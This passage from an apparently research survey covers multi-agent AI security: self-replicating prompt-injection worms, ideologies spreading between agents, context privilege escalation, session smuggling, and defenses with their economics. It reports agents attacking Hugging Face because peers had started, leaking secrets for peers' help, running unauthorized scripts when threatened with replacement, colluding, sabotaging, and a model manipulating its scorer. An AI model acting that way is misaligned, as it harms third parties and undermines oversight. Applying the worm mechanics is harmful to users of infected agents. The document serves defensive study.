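By 2026, researchers were testing software that people actually use. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), first released as *ClawWorm*, attacked unmodified copies of OpenClaw on an isolated network. OpenClaw, the framework from the inbox incident, has more than 40,000 active instances and loads certain configuration files into the system prompt at the start of every session. If an agent copies a stranger's message into one of these files, the message moves from one of the least trusted parts of the context to the most trusted.

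The researchers ran 2,250 trials with five models, delivering the worm through a web page, an add-on package or a direct message. They counted a trial as a success only if the worm's text got into the configuration file, its harmful action ran after a restart, and the agent then passed the text on.

| Model | Web page | Add-on | Direct message | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 66% | 91% | 96% | 84% |
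| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73% | 89% | 71% | 78% |
| GLM-5 | 39% | 90% | 39% | 56% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 42% | 87% | 39% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 37% | 53% | 31% | 40% |
| All | 51% | 82% | 55% | 63% |

GLM-5 resisted most web pages and direct messages but accepted nine out of ten add-ons. A single resistance score for a model would not show this difference.

No agent removed the text once it was in the file, and it was still there after five restarts in all 90 follow-up trials. When the researchers ran the agent's tools in a sandbox that discarded changes to its configuration files, no infections took hold. Blocking shell commands stopped the harmful action, but agents still passed the text on in 70% of trials.

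Exact copying mattered here too. Add-ons delivered the same file every time, and each further step of the chain succeeded 96% of the time. With direct messages, the models had to write the text out again, the wording became vaguer, and the rate was 74%. If those rates held at every step, a five-step chain would succeed 82% of the time with add-ons and 22% with direct messages.

Zhang and colleagues projected from their results how the worm would spread through 40,000 agents with five contacts each per cycle. If operators cleaned 5% of infected agents per cycle, infection would level off at 95% to 97% of agents, depending on the model. If they cleaned half, it would level off at 37% to 58%. With one contact per cycle and half of the infected agents cleaned, the worm would die out. As in *Agent Smith*, the infection persists only if an agent infects others faster than it recovers.

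The projection is probably too pessimistic. It assumes every contact is as likely to cause infection as a trial was, but a trial allowed up to three attempts of eight turns each in a quiet channel. The researchers acknowledge that traffic in real channels would dilute the message and that people might notice it.

An adapted version of the worm also succeeded in 57% of trials on Hermes Agent, a framework separate from OpenClaw. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes a worm that spreads between frameworks through files that persist between sessions. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI found self-copying injections in its own testing, where agents in simulated environments copied the text into their emails and files. OpenAI saw no effects outside the simulations and plans to train future models against this behavior.

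### Ideas that agents agree to spread

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), from Anthropic and the Swiss university EPFL, studied a slower kind of infection, in which an agent reads a message, accepts its idea and decides to tell others. They had a language model write candidate texts and repeatedly revise the ones that spread best. Their results are therefore for heavily optimized texts, and an ordinary message would presumably spread much less.

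In the first setting, six agents worked on a shared coding project, and one of them had instructions to promote an ideology to the others. Concern for whales spread among agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5 and among those running on Gemini 3 Flash. The belief that AI should dominate humans spread among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Haiku 4.5. When the instructed agent could write to only one teammate, the ideology rarely spread beyond that teammate.

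In the second setting, a chain, an infected agent and a clean one exchanged messages for ten turns each, and then the researchers wiped both contexts. Only what an agent had saved in its files could carry over to the next meeting. As in OpenClaw, one of those files described the agent's identity and went into its system prompt.

Ideologies often changed as they moved along the chain, because each agent restated them. After several agents, one text promoting American dominance had become a note about depending on a particular type of processor and operating system, yet it kept spreading just as well. The most stable texts included a request to copy them word for word. The researchers also tested texts that included a request for an action, such as leaving a file that advertised a cryptocurrency, and the best of these spread at a nearly constant rate from one agent to the next.

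### What the 55% and 17% measure

In the chain experiment, already infected agents that had saved the text in an identity file infected the next agent 55% of the time, compared with 17% for those that had saved it in an ordinary file. These figures should not be read as the chance that each kind of file infects an agent.

| Where the sender had saved the text | Next agent infected | Sender failed to pass it on | Receiver didn't adopt it |
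|---|---|---|---|
| Identity file | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Other files | 17% | 68% | 14% |

Most of the gap comes from how often senders passed the text on. An agent that had saved the text in an ordinary file started its next session without it in the system prompt, and often never mentioned it. When senders did pass the text on, receivers adopted it 71% of the time if it came from an identity file and 55% of the time if it came from an ordinary file. If agents using ordinary files had passed the text on as often as those using identity files, their 17% would have been about 42%.

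The agents chose where to save the text, so the location may not explain the whole difference. Only 12% of the infected agents kept the text out of their identity files, and they may have been less convinced by it in the first place. Assigning the location at random would show how much the file itself matters, though the OpenClaw sandbox results also suggest that a persistent place in the system prompt is important.

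### Why some agents resisted

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune to the action texts. Even when the researchers put one directly in its identity file, it deleted the text and warned the other agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant. But GPT-5.4 was about as easy to infect as Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, so general ability is a poor guide to resistance. Sonnet and Gemini treated self-copying as a warning sign, which probably protected them more than their ability did.

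Agents with no task and a blank identity file were the easiest to infect. Having a task reduced the spread, mainly because infected agents worked on it instead of passing the text on. Agents were also more suspicious when the researchers told them they were on a social network.

A short warning about self-spreading ideas stopped the action texts entirely. Papadopoulos and colleagues then tried more than 150 new texts designed to get around it with Claude Haiku 4.5, and none spread beyond one agent. Written rules worked less well on OpenClaw, where the strictest set only lowered the worm's success from 65% to 37%. The two studies used different models and attacks, but the wording of the defenses may also explain part of the difference. The successful warning told agents to refuse any request that they both do something and pass it on, and a self-copying text can't easily work without such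 a request. The OpenClaw rules mostly concerned commands and changes to configuration files, and an add-on could present those as routine setup.

### Infection compared with flooding

If a 300-token message copies itself to 1,000 agents and each reads it once, they read 300,000 tokens in total, but the message fills only 0.03% of each agent's million-token context window. The original sender wrote 300 tokens and contacted one agent. A limit on message length would not stop this, while source tagging and "vaccination" at least target the copying.

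Flooding, by contrast, doesn't need the receiver's help. Papadopoulos and colleagues point out that this can make it the easier option on a public network where anyone can reach everyone. They searched about 700,000 posts from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found roughly 2,000 that tried to get other agents to spread something. Some of these seemed to have succeeded, but a few accounts had written most of the posts. In the most prominent case, seven accounts posted at the same steady rate, and activity died down soon after they stopped. The case closest to an infection was a mock religion, which briefly attracted posts from other agents after its main promoter slowed down.

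Other text can also hinder an infection. When the researchers built their own version of Moltbook, they couldn't find a message that spread past the first agent without a malicious install script. Agents saw many unrelated posts, and those that accepted the message mixed it with other topics when they reposted it.

None of these studies appears to have varied the length of the infectious message. Gu and colleagues varied how much chat history agents kept, from 3 exchanges to 15, and found no consistent effect. But the jailbreak was in an image, so this is weak evidence about long texts. Papadopoulos and colleagues say they didn't explore the effect of long contexts.

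Zhang and colleagues came closest, by measuring how much repeated attempts helped. Allowing up to three attempts instead of one raised the worm's success rate from 54% to 78% with DeepSeek-V3.2 and from 48% to 56% with GLM-5. They suggest that repeated interaction wears down a model's defenses, but the later attempts may simply have been extra chances. Three independent attempts that each had a 54% chance of working would succeed at least once in 90% of trials, more than the 78% observed. The observed rate may be lower because some versions of the attack were likely to fail however often the worm tried.

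Infection and flooding could still reinforce each other. Infected OpenClaw agents sent the worm along with their ordinary replies, so several of them in one channel could fill it with copies. To test this, an experimenter could show a clean agent one, five or twenty copies of the same message, padded with unrelated text to the same total length. If twenty copies infected agents more often than one copy did, a spreading message would become more infectious as it filled the channel. A busy channel would offer some protection if the unrelated text lowered the infection rate.

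## Trust boundaries between agents

A trust boundary is a point where text from a less trusted source enters an agent and should carry less authority. The OpenClaw worm became powerful when an agent copied a stranger's message into a file that its harness loads into the system prompt, which a trust boundary should prevent. Some defenses enforce these boundaries fairly well against false instructions. Fewer limit the amount of text, and none reliably stops a bad argument that appears to be made in good faith.

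### What authority a peer should have

An agent has to act on some of what other agents tell it. If a supplier's agent reports that a part is out of stock, a purchasing agent should take that into account and can accept a later delivery date if its instructions allow. But the supplier's agent shouldn't be able to raise the purchasing agent's price ceiling or approve an order on behalf of the purchasing agent's manager. A sensible rule is that a peer can supply facts and make requests but can't grant permissions. An agent that delegates work has more authority, since it assigns the task, but it shouldn't be able to pass on permissions it doesn't have.

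Agents don't reliably follow this rule on their own. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that shared a message board attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, agents reasoned that they should continue the attack because their peers had already started it. The foundation cautions that agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat on their task. Their peers' example may therefore have given them more of an excuse than a new goal.

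The agents also improvised rules about who could decide what. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) describes them using words such as "HOLD" and "VETO" to manage shared files. One agent announced a countdown and checked for precedents before overwriting an absent teammate's file, while another allowed about forty seconds for objections.

Peers can also offer help in exchange for something they shouldn't get. AE Studio, a software company that also does AI safety research, tested this in a hackathon experiment. Agents posted a secret in 1 of 43 ordinary trials (2%) and in about 27 of 181 trials (15%) where peers set conditions for their help. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance if the trials were otherwise alike, but the sevenfold ratio is very uncertain because the ordinary trials had only one leak.

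In *Replacement threat drives AI agents to execute unauthorized scripts*, Udinmwen (2026) describes the models as cheap coding models, so stronger models might leak less. Agents also ran untrusted scripts twice as often when told they would be replaced if they failed. Conditional offers and threats can both be short, so limiting message length would do little to stop them.

### How a harness assigns privilege

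Roles are the main way to tell a model how much authority a piece of text has, but none of OpenAI's five roles is for peer agents, so the harness has to put a peer's message in a role meant for something else. In the user role, a request from the supplier's agent would have the same authority as one from the purchasing agent's own user. The tool role would give it the same authority as a web page, which is appropriate for a supplier's message but would make it harder for a main agent to assign work to another agent.

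Roles mainly determine which instruction takes priority when two conflict. A false claim about market prices doesn't conflict with any instruction, so putting it in a less trusted role may do little to reduce its influence.

The harness can also assign the wrong role. Li and colleagues describe each source of text in a context as

$$S = (s, \rho, \sigma)$$

Here $s$ is the text, $\rho$ is its role, and $\sigma$ is its scope, which can be one session, one project or all of a user's projects. In context privilege escalation, an attacker's text moves from source $j$ to source $k$, where it has a more trusted role or a wider scope:

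$$\rho_j < \rho_k \quad \text{or} \quad \sigma_j < \sigma_k$$

The OpenClaw worm gained both when an agent saved it to a configuration file.

Li and colleagues found 282 vulnerable sources in the 12 harnesses, an average of about 24 each, and successfully attacked all 12. Some of these sources are easy to overlook. When Claude Code started in a code repository, it put the five most recent commit messages in the system role. Commit messages are programmers' notes about their changes, and in an open project the programmer may be a stranger. Seven harnesses put the names and descriptions of skills, which are add-on instruction files that third parties often write, in their most trusted role. The count of 282 measures how many routes into a context an attacker could exploit, but not how often a model would obey the inserted text.

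The underlying fault is that these harnesses assigned a role according to where they found the text and not who wrote it. One remedy would be to cap the role of copied text at the role of its original source:

$$\rho_{\text{copy}} = \min(\rho_{\text{file}},\ \rho_{\text{source}})$$

Giving text the same role as its source would work when software copies the text exactly. But when a model reads ten sources and writes a note in its own words, the harness can't easily trace each sentence to its source. To be safe, it would have to give the whole note the role of the least trusted source. An agent that had read one web page could then never write itself a trusted note about anything else.

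Li and colleagues suggest that harnesses load fewer sources, filter out escalation attempts, and disclose more about how they build a context. Codex and Gemini CLI have new versions meant to reduce the risk. Better role assignment would mainly help against false instructions and less against flooding, since a long message takes up just as much of the context in a less trusted role.

### Marking who wrote the text

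A simpler defense is to label each message with its source. Lee and Tiwari tested this against their self-copying injections with LLM Tagging, in which the harness puts the sending agent's name at the start of its response. Tagging alone cut the attack's success rate by only 5%. They point out that ordinary injections can succeed even when the model is told that the text comes from an email.

The tag worked much better with a second defense. Attacks succeeded 16% of the time when the harness also repeated the user's instructions around each agent's response, and 3% when it added a rule never to modify those instructions. They never succeeded when the harness also used marking, which inserts a special symbol to distinguish agents' text from the user's. The tag identifies who wrote the text, and the other defenses may help the receiver decide how to use that information.

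The zero success rate may not hold against other attacks. Marking alone also stopped every attack at first, but after Lee and Tiwari changed the injected text to neutralize the symbol, 76% of attacks succeeded. They wrote their attacks by hand and warn that automatically generated ones could bypass the tag.

Weng and colleagues also found that labeling outside text was a weak defense on its own. When they wrapped the text in delimiters, attacks succeeded in 34.7% of samples, compared with 28.8% without any defense. The increase could be due to chance, but the delimiters showed no sign of helping. The injected text looked like evidence for the task, such as a service charge on a bill, so knowing that it came from outside gave the agent little reason to reject it.

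Cryptographic signatures make a label harder to forge. MINT Research reports that after one agent on the OpenAI agents' message board accidentally posted under another's name, the agents began to sign their messages. Nineteen of them published keys and sent 429 signed messages in one day. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that one agent had acted on a signature without checking it. The harness could check signatures automatically and reject any message that fails.

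A valid signature shows who sent a message, not whether the message is true. Sender labels also don't shorten messages, and Qwen2.5-7B yielded to padding even though the transcript named the sender as "Participant1". Labels could help against an operator that poses as several agents, but only if they identify the operator. Otherwise, ten agents run by one operator, each with its own valid key, would still look independent.

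### Tracing an action back to its evidence

Weng and colleagues propose ARGUS, a defense that checks what supports an action before the agent takes it. They illustrate it with an electricity bill that comes with an attacker's note asking for a second payment.

ARGUS first records the system prompt and the user's request as trusted. From the request it extracts three conditions that any action must meet. These stay fixed for the whole task, much as constraint pinning preserves rules through compaction. When the agent opens the bill, ARGUS divides the text into spans and labels each one benign if it fits the task and earlier trusted text supports it, and anomalous otherwise. The amount due is benign, while the note about a second account is anomalous. ARGUS leaves both in the context because agents sometimes need harmless text that looks out of place.

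When the agent proposes a payment, ARGUS traces the amount and the account number back to their source spans. If either depends on an anomalous span, ARGUS checks whether the benign spans alone would justify the same value. It also checks the payment against the three conditions. The payment to the electricity company passes. The second payment fails because only the attacker's note contains its account number, so ARGUS blocks it and gives the agent a hint about what to verify.

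The table compares ARGUS with some of the other defenses in the same test. GPT-4o-mini ran both the agent and ARGUS.

| Defense | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed when not attacked | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8% | 92.5% | 1.00× |
| Delimiters around outside text | 34.7% | 92.5% | 0.96× |
| Request repeated after each tool result | 18.8% | 75.0% | 14.11× |
| Only tools the request calls for (ToolFilter) | 8.8% | 65.0% | 0.81× |
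| Plan made from the request alone (ACE) | 11.6% | 80.0% | 1.26× |
| Second run with masking, then comparison (MELON) | 1.6% | 65.0% | 1.27× |
| ARGUS | 3.8% | 87.5% | 1.24× |

ARGUS had the best balance of security and usefulness. Of the 37 tasks (out of 40) that the agent could complete without ARGUS or MELON, it failed two with ARGUS and 11 with MELON. Labeling individual spans was essential, because attacks succeeded 25.0% of the time when the researchers treated each document as a single benign block.

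But an attacker could still disrupt the work. Agents with ARGUS completed the user's task in only 34.1% of samples that contained an attack, slightly less often than agents with no defense.

ARGUS was weakest against attacks hidden in messages between agents. When researchers rewrote the attacks with full knowledge of how ARGUS works, the overall success rate rose only to 5.9%. But for attacks hidden in a handoff from another agent, it rose from 2.5% to 15.0%, or from one of 40 samples to six. This is probably because handoffs normally contain instructions, so a false instruction doesn't look out of place.

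ARGUS therefore stops most false instructions. It doesn't reduce the amount of text, and a flood would give it more spans to label. It might still block an action that resulted from padding, because meaningless text can't justify a payment, but nobody has tested this. ARGUS also checks only actions that change something, so it wouldn't stop a flood from changing the agent's beliefs or its answer to a question.

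An argument that looks honest could get past ARGUS more easily. For example, a supplier could use relevant but selective market data to persuade a purchasing agent with a $10,000 limit to pay $9,900 for something it could get for $8,000. The price is within the limit and the data appears to support it, so ARGUS would be unlikely to reject it.

### Reading untrusted text in a separate context

A harness can also keep untrusted text away from the agent that acts. A subagent with a fresh context could read a supplier's 40,000-token proposal and send the main agent a 200-token report. This protects the main agent's standing instructions from most of the flood if the harness limits the report's length.

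The subagent still has to read the whole proposal. If the padding persuades it, the main agent gets a short, confident recommendation and never sees the padding. False instructions can also reach the main agent if the subagent repeats them.

A fixed report format would help. A subagent that can return only a price, a quantity and a delivery date can't include an instruction or an argument. This fits the experiment on recall votes in Taiwan, where agents that received only a rating and a confidence level drifted much less than agents that also received reasons. But a fixed format can also leave out important information, such as a warning about a safety defect, and it doesn't prevent the subagent from reporting a false price.

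A fresh context can still contain outside text. Li and colleagues found that Kimi CLI's harness automatically gave recent commit messages to its "explore" subagent, which investigates a code repository.

ACE and ToolFilter keep untrusted text out of the agent's planning. ACE makes an abstract plan from the user's request and holds the agent to it, while ToolFilter uses the request to select which tools the agent may use. Neither works well when the right action depends on what the agent reads. If a user writes "do what Alice asked in her email", the agent can't plan the task before opening the email. ToolFilter also let a fraudulent electricity payment through, because it used the same payment tool as the real payment.

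### Long exchanges and limits on what a peer can add

Unlike a document, a live agent can adapt to the messages it receives. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated this risk with an attack it calls agent session smuggling. The team used Agent2Agent, an open protocol that lets agents from different organizations work together and remember earlier turns of an exchange.

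In the demonstration, a user asked a financial assistant for news about the AI market, and the assistant passed the request to a research assistant that was secretly malicious. Before answering, the research assistant asked a series of apparently harmless follow-up questions, and the financial assistant's replies revealed its system instructions, its tools and the user's earlier conversation. The financial assistant's log has 17 entries between the request and the final answer, but an ordinary chat interface would probably show the user only the answer.

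In a second demonstration, the research assistant got the financial assistant to buy ten shares that the user hadn't asked for. Only four log entries separated the request from the answer.

Palo Alto Networks says long exchanges are risky because the attacker can build trust and adjust its approach. That is plausible, but the company's two successful demonstrations don't show that length made the attacks work, because they included no success rate or comparison with shorter exchanges. A useful test would give the malicious agent one, four or sixteen turns with the same total number of tokens. The company hadn't seen the attack in real use and doesn't consider it a flaw in the protocol, since any system that remembers a conversation could have the same problem.

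Some of its recommended defenses depend less on the model's judgment than others:

- The harness can pause before a sensitive action and ask the user for approval through a channel that the model can't influence. This would have stopped the share purchase if the user had read the request carefully.
- The harness can compare each message with the original request and end the session if the topic changes. An order to buy shares would stand out in a request for news, but a clarifying question might not.
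- Agents can present signed descriptions of their identity and abilities. This prevents impersonation, but a real partner can still turn malicious.

A harness could also limit how much text each peer can add. If an agent's context contains only 2,000 tokens of instructions and at most 2,000 tokens from each peer, one peer can't reduce the instructions' share below half, but ten peers can reduce it to 9%. The limit should apply to each operator rather than each agent, because an operator could otherwise get around it by creating more agents.

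A token limit is the most direct way to reduce excess volume, but it does little else. In the padding experiment, a short restatement of the claim worked as well as long filler, and false instructions can be just as short. A turn limit would give an adaptive attacker fewer chances, but it would have to be strict to prevent an attack like the one that led to the share purchase.

Limits also restrict honest peers. A coding agent that reports a fault may need to send a 5,000-token error log. It could put the log in a file and send a short description, letting the receiver decide how much to read or have a subagent read it.

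### How much cooperation security costs

Agents that distrust every message are hard to attack but not very useful to one another. In *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) measured both resistance and usefulness, whereas the tests of the defensive prompt against weak arguments measured only resistance. The researchers simulated a chemistry lab run by seven agents and sent one of them a malicious message meant to make the group cause an explosion. They ran 36 simulations for each combination of defense and model, using five OpenAI models from 2023 and 2024.

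Two of the defenses added safety instructions to the system prompt. The other two were "vaccines", false memories in which the agent had already received a malicious message and handled it safely. In the passive versions, the instructions or memories had the agent be wary of malicious messages or refuse them. In the active versions, they also had it try to stop the messages from spreading, for example by warning others. A separate test measured how often agents complied with unusual but harmless requests.

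| Defense | Simulations without an explosion | Harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instructions | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active instructions | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

Only the safety instructions showed a trade-off between security and collaboration, although the paper's abstract describes the trade-off as general. The instructions improved security by about 11 percentage points and cut cooperation by 26 to 35 points. The vaccines left cooperation unchanged. The active vaccine had the highest security score, but its lead over the instructions could be due to chance, as could the passive vaccine's improvement over no defense.

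The difference was largest for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. With active instructions, no simulation ended in an explosion, but the model accepted only 16.7% of harmless requests, down from 91.7%. The passive vaccine also prevented every explosion, and the model still accepted 91.7% of harmless requests. GPT-4o-mini got no benefit from the passive vaccine, but the active vaccine raised its security score from 50.0% to 86.1%.

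An example of a malicious message may help an agent recognize similar ones, while a general warning makes it suspicious of anything unusual. The harmless requests were unusual by design, so the test may overstate how much the instructions would disrupt routine work. It also measured whether agents accepted requests, not whether the group did its job well. Because every attack was a malicious instruction, the results don't show whether a vaccine would help an agent resist a long message or a misleading argument.

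## Proposals from cooperative AI and the economics of messages

Filters and privilege rules leave the receiver to deal with whatever a sender writes. Researchers in cooperative AI and economics have also studied what a sender gains from a message and how much it should pay to send one. Their ideas could make padding unprofitable in some dealings between agents. But the charge for sending a message might have to be thousands of times the cost of generating the text, and it wouldn't stop a sender that can persuade in a few words.

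### What cooperative AI studies

Cooperative AI is the study of how AI agents with different owners and goals can reach outcomes that benefit all of them. Most safety research focuses on whether a single system does what its owner wants. That isn't enough when systems interact, because a buyer's agent and a seller's agent can each serve their owner faithfully and still fail to reach a deal that both owners would have liked.

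The field's main survey of risks, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), sorts failures into miscoordination between agents with the same goal, conflict between agents with different goals, and collusion, where agents cooperate when they shouldn't. Anthropic has since seen all three in Claude agents, according to *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026). Groups of agents overlooked facts that only one member had, pricing agents colluded, and agents with incompatible goals resorted to sabotage. Context flooding is usually a form of conflict, since the sender gains at the receiver's expense.

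One source of conflict is information asymmetry, where one agent knows something relevant that the other doesn't. The seller of a used car may know it is good, but the buyer can't take the seller's word for it, so the sale may fall through. Hammond and colleagues recommend giving agents ways to prove private facts. For the car, a short certificate of its condition could replace forty pages of sales talk. Sellers with the best cars would provide one, and buyers would then suspect the sellers who didn't, which would give those with the next-best cars a reason to provide one too.

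The report describes manipulation between AI agents as under-explored, but one of its examples resembles flooding. Traders can "spoof" a market by placing orders they don't mean to carry out. When researchers adapted spoofing to get past detectors, it became less effective, much as odd spellings get spam past a filter but weaken the message. A filter for padding might not weaken flooding by a language model in the same way, because the model can write relevant-looking text about as easily as gibberish.

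To study network effects, Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles. The share of factual questions it could answer from the text fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. They recommend monitoring whole networks as well as individual agents, and using a variety of underlying models so that agents don't all fail in the same way.

On security, they warn that many weak agents can combine to do what one strong agent can't, as in attacks that overwhelm a website with traffic from thousands of computers. They recommend secure protocols, limits on access to resources, unique agent identifiers and tests with several agents at once. They don't list the amount of text an agent receives as a risk, though limits on resources could cover space in an agent's context.

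### Identity, reputation and delegation

Several groups proposed parts of this infrastructure in 2026. *AIP* (2026) points out that the two main agent protocols, MCP and Agent2Agent, specify how agents communicate but not who they are. It proposes a signed token that shows who delegated a task and what the delegate may do. *Provable Authority* (2026) reviews the protocols that Google, Visa, and OpenAI with Stripe have published for purchases by agents. Google's protocol turns the user's approval into a signed mandate for a particular transaction.

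In *LDP*, Prakash (2026) proposes identity cards that describe an agent's underlying model and the quality of its work. Agents would also negotiate the format of their messages and track where claims come from and whether anyone has verified them.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes a framework for whole delegation chains. Each agent would pass on only the permissions that a subtask needs. If A delegates to B and B to C, B would check C's work and send A a signed report on it. Before assigning a task, an agent would check how full the other agent's context is. The framework also includes waiting periods and rising fees to stop agents from passing a task back and forth.

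ERC-8004, a standard launched in January 2026, gives agents public identities and lets others rate them on a blockchain, a shared record that no single company controls. *AgentCity* (2026) would require agents to lock up a stake and lose part of it if caught cheating.

In the slightly older *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) make the proposal that comes closest to addressing flooding. They consider an agent that fills a shared database with redundant text, which makes searches less accurate and more expensive for everyone else. They would charge a fee that rises with the text's similarity to existing entries. They also suggest a tiny tax on each interaction to discourage "agentic spam", including brute-force negotiation.

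| Proposal | Mechanism | Relation to flooding |
|---|---|---|
| *Distributional AGI Safety* | Fee for redundant text, tax on interactions | Addresses excess volume |
| *Intelligent AI Delegation* | Narrow permissions, signed reports | Applicable: a delegator could notice a nearly full context |
| *AIP* | Signed delegation tokens | Applicable: could help tie a quota to an operator |
| *LDP* | Identity cards, negotiated formats | Applicable: a receiver could insist on a short format |
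| ERC-8004 | Public identities and ratings | Applicable: ratings could penalize padding |
| *AgentCity* | Stakes that cheats partly lose | Applicable: a stake could serve as a deposit |

Even the fee and the tax would need changes to work against context flooding. A fee based only on similarity would charge little for gibberish, because random tokens resemble nothing in the database. It would charge more for independent confirmation of a fact, which looks redundant but can be valuable. The paper acknowledges that some redundancy is useful and that the fee would need better estimates of what information is worth. A tax on each interaction would not limit message length, since a sender could put everything into one long message and pay once.

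### Why free messages carry little information

The economic argument starts with *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). In its model, a sender knows something the receiver doesn't and can send any message without penalty. The receiver then chooses an action that affects both of them. If their interests differ, the sender reports only a rough category, which can be finer when their interests are closer.

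For example, suppose a part's quality $\theta$ is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The buyer wants an accurate estimate, while the seller wants the estimate to be higher than the truth by $b$. With two messages, "low" and "high", the buyer estimates the average quality in each category. A seller whose part is exactly at the boundary $t$ must be indifferent between the two estimates, so the estimate it wants lies halfway between them:

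$$t + b = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{t}{2} + \frac{1+t}{2}\right) \quad\Rightarrow\quad t = \frac{1}{2} - 2b$$

With $b = 0.1$, the boundary is 0.3, and the seller can credibly say only whether the quality is above or below it. If $b$ is 0.25 or more, the seller can't credibly say anything about the quality. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, when one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, free messages leave both sides no better off than meaningless babble would.

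In this model, a forty-page message can convey no more than a single word, and padding wouldn't sway a buyer that understands the seller's incentives. Flooding therefore exploits buyers that don't reason this way. Training buyers to ask why a seller is telling them something could help as much as charging the seller. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) makes a useful start by treating a message's strategic content and generic text as separate possible causes of its effect.

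### Making the sender pay

In *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*, Dwork and Naor (1992) proposed making people do some computation before they could send an email. The computation had to be moderately hard, and for email the result also had to be easy to check. If each message takes ten seconds of computation, one machine can send at most 8,640 a day, which hardly affects an ordinary user but makes mass spamming impractical. In the version Abadi describes in *Moderately Hard Memory Bound Functions*, senders the recipient has already approved don't have to do the computation.

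Agents currently have nearly the opposite arrangement. According to *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026), providers charge for both input and output tokens. The sender of a long message pays once to generate it, while the receiver pays to read it, possibly on every later turn.

Van Zandt (2004), in *Information Overload in a Network of Targeted Communication*, explains why a charge can help senders too. When messages are cheap, the receiver's attention is what limits communication. A charge shifts screening to the senders, who already know what their messages contain. Van Zandt shows that if communication is cheap, a tax on messages can make every sender better off, provided that the senders get the money back in equal shares or know enough about the receivers.

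Suppose 100 senders each write to a receiver that reads ten messages at random. Being read is worth $5 to ten of the senders and 20 cents to the other 90. Each message has a 10% chance of being read, so the average gain is 50 cents for the first group and 2 cents for the second. If each message carries a charge of 25 cents, the 90 stop writing and the receiver reads all ten remaining messages. Those ten senders gain $4.75 each. Dividing the $2.50 of revenue among all 100 senders gives each 2.5 cents, so even those that stopped writing get more than the 2 cents they averaged before.

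That example is about congestion, not deception. *Attention Manipulation and Information Overload* (Persson, 2013) comes closer to flooding by modeling a receiver with limited attention. In the model, competition between senders can leave the receiver knowing less, and a single sender may overload the receiver on purpose.

### When padding stops paying

A sender that wants to maximize its profit will add padding if

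$$\Delta p \times V > c$$

Here $\Delta p$ is the increase in the chance of success, $V$ is what success is worth to the sender, and $c$ is the cost of the extra text. Meaningless padding raised one small model's persuasion rate by 16 percentage points. If success is worth $10, the expected gain is 0.16 × $10 = $1.60, so charging more than $1.60 for the extra text removes the incentive.

This assumes that the sender maximizes its average profit, can predict how the receiver will react, gets nothing if it fails and has no reputation to lose. It also assumes that the sender can't avoid the charge and that the 16 points apply to this receiver. Against a model that marks down wordy answers, padding wouldn't raise the sender's profit even if it were free.

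The padding averaged about 362 tokens, so a charge of $1.60 comes to roughly $4,400 per million tokens. That is more than 7,000 times the $0.60 per million that GPT-4o-mini's output cost in the MIT negotiation tournament. At the same rate, an honest agent would pay about $22 to send a 5,000-token error log.

A lower charge would shorten the padding without eliminating it. In the padding experiment, 500 tokens of padding added 19.1 points and 1,000 added 21.5. At 10 cents per 100 tokens, the second 500 tokens would earn the sender 24 cents but cost 50, so the sender would do better to stop at 500.

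A more basic weakness of a charge on length is that it would keep the receiver's context short without making the receiver wrong any less often. At 0.44 cents per token, the 20-token restatement that persuaded as often as full-length padding would cost about 9 cents and still bring in $1.60.

### Quotas and refundable deposits

A quota makes text free up to a limit and unavailable beyond it. The limit is the same whether success is worth $10 or $10,000, while a fixed charge stops deterring padding once the stakes are high enough. At $1,000 per success, padding is worth $160. But a sender still has an incentive to use its full quota. If the quota left room for 200 tokens of padding, the sender would gain 9.3 points, or 93 cents in the $10 example.

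With a deposit, the sender gets its money back unless someone judges that the message was padded. If the judge catches padding with probability $q$ and the sender then loses a share $s$ of its deposit $D$, padding stops paying when

$$q \times s \times D > \Delta p \times V$$

*AgentCity* assumes that the system catches 80.5% of cheating and takes 33% of the stake each time. The stake must then be about 3.8 times the gain from cheating, or $6.02 in the $1.60 example. If the judge wrongly penalized an honest sender 2% of the time, the sender would lose only about 4 cents per message on average.

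Deposits are therefore more promising than flat charges. Economists use the term "burning money", which Kartik discusses in *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money*, for a cost that is the same for every sender, honest or not. A flat charge on text is close to that, because it costs a truthful seller as much as a deceptive one. A deposit costs the deceptive seller more, as long as the judge is reasonably accurate.

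The judge who decides whether a sender forfeits its deposit is also the weak point of the scheme. A receiver that keeps forfeited deposits has a reason to call honest messages padding. *Distributional AGI Safety* proposes that an independent AI overseer decide instead, but the overseer has to read the flood of text and may be swayed by it. In an experiment by Hammond and colleagues, a small model trained partly on documents about prompt injection tried to manipulate its scorer in 4% of cases when it believed the scorer was another model, and never when it believed the scorer was human.

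### Charges and richer senders

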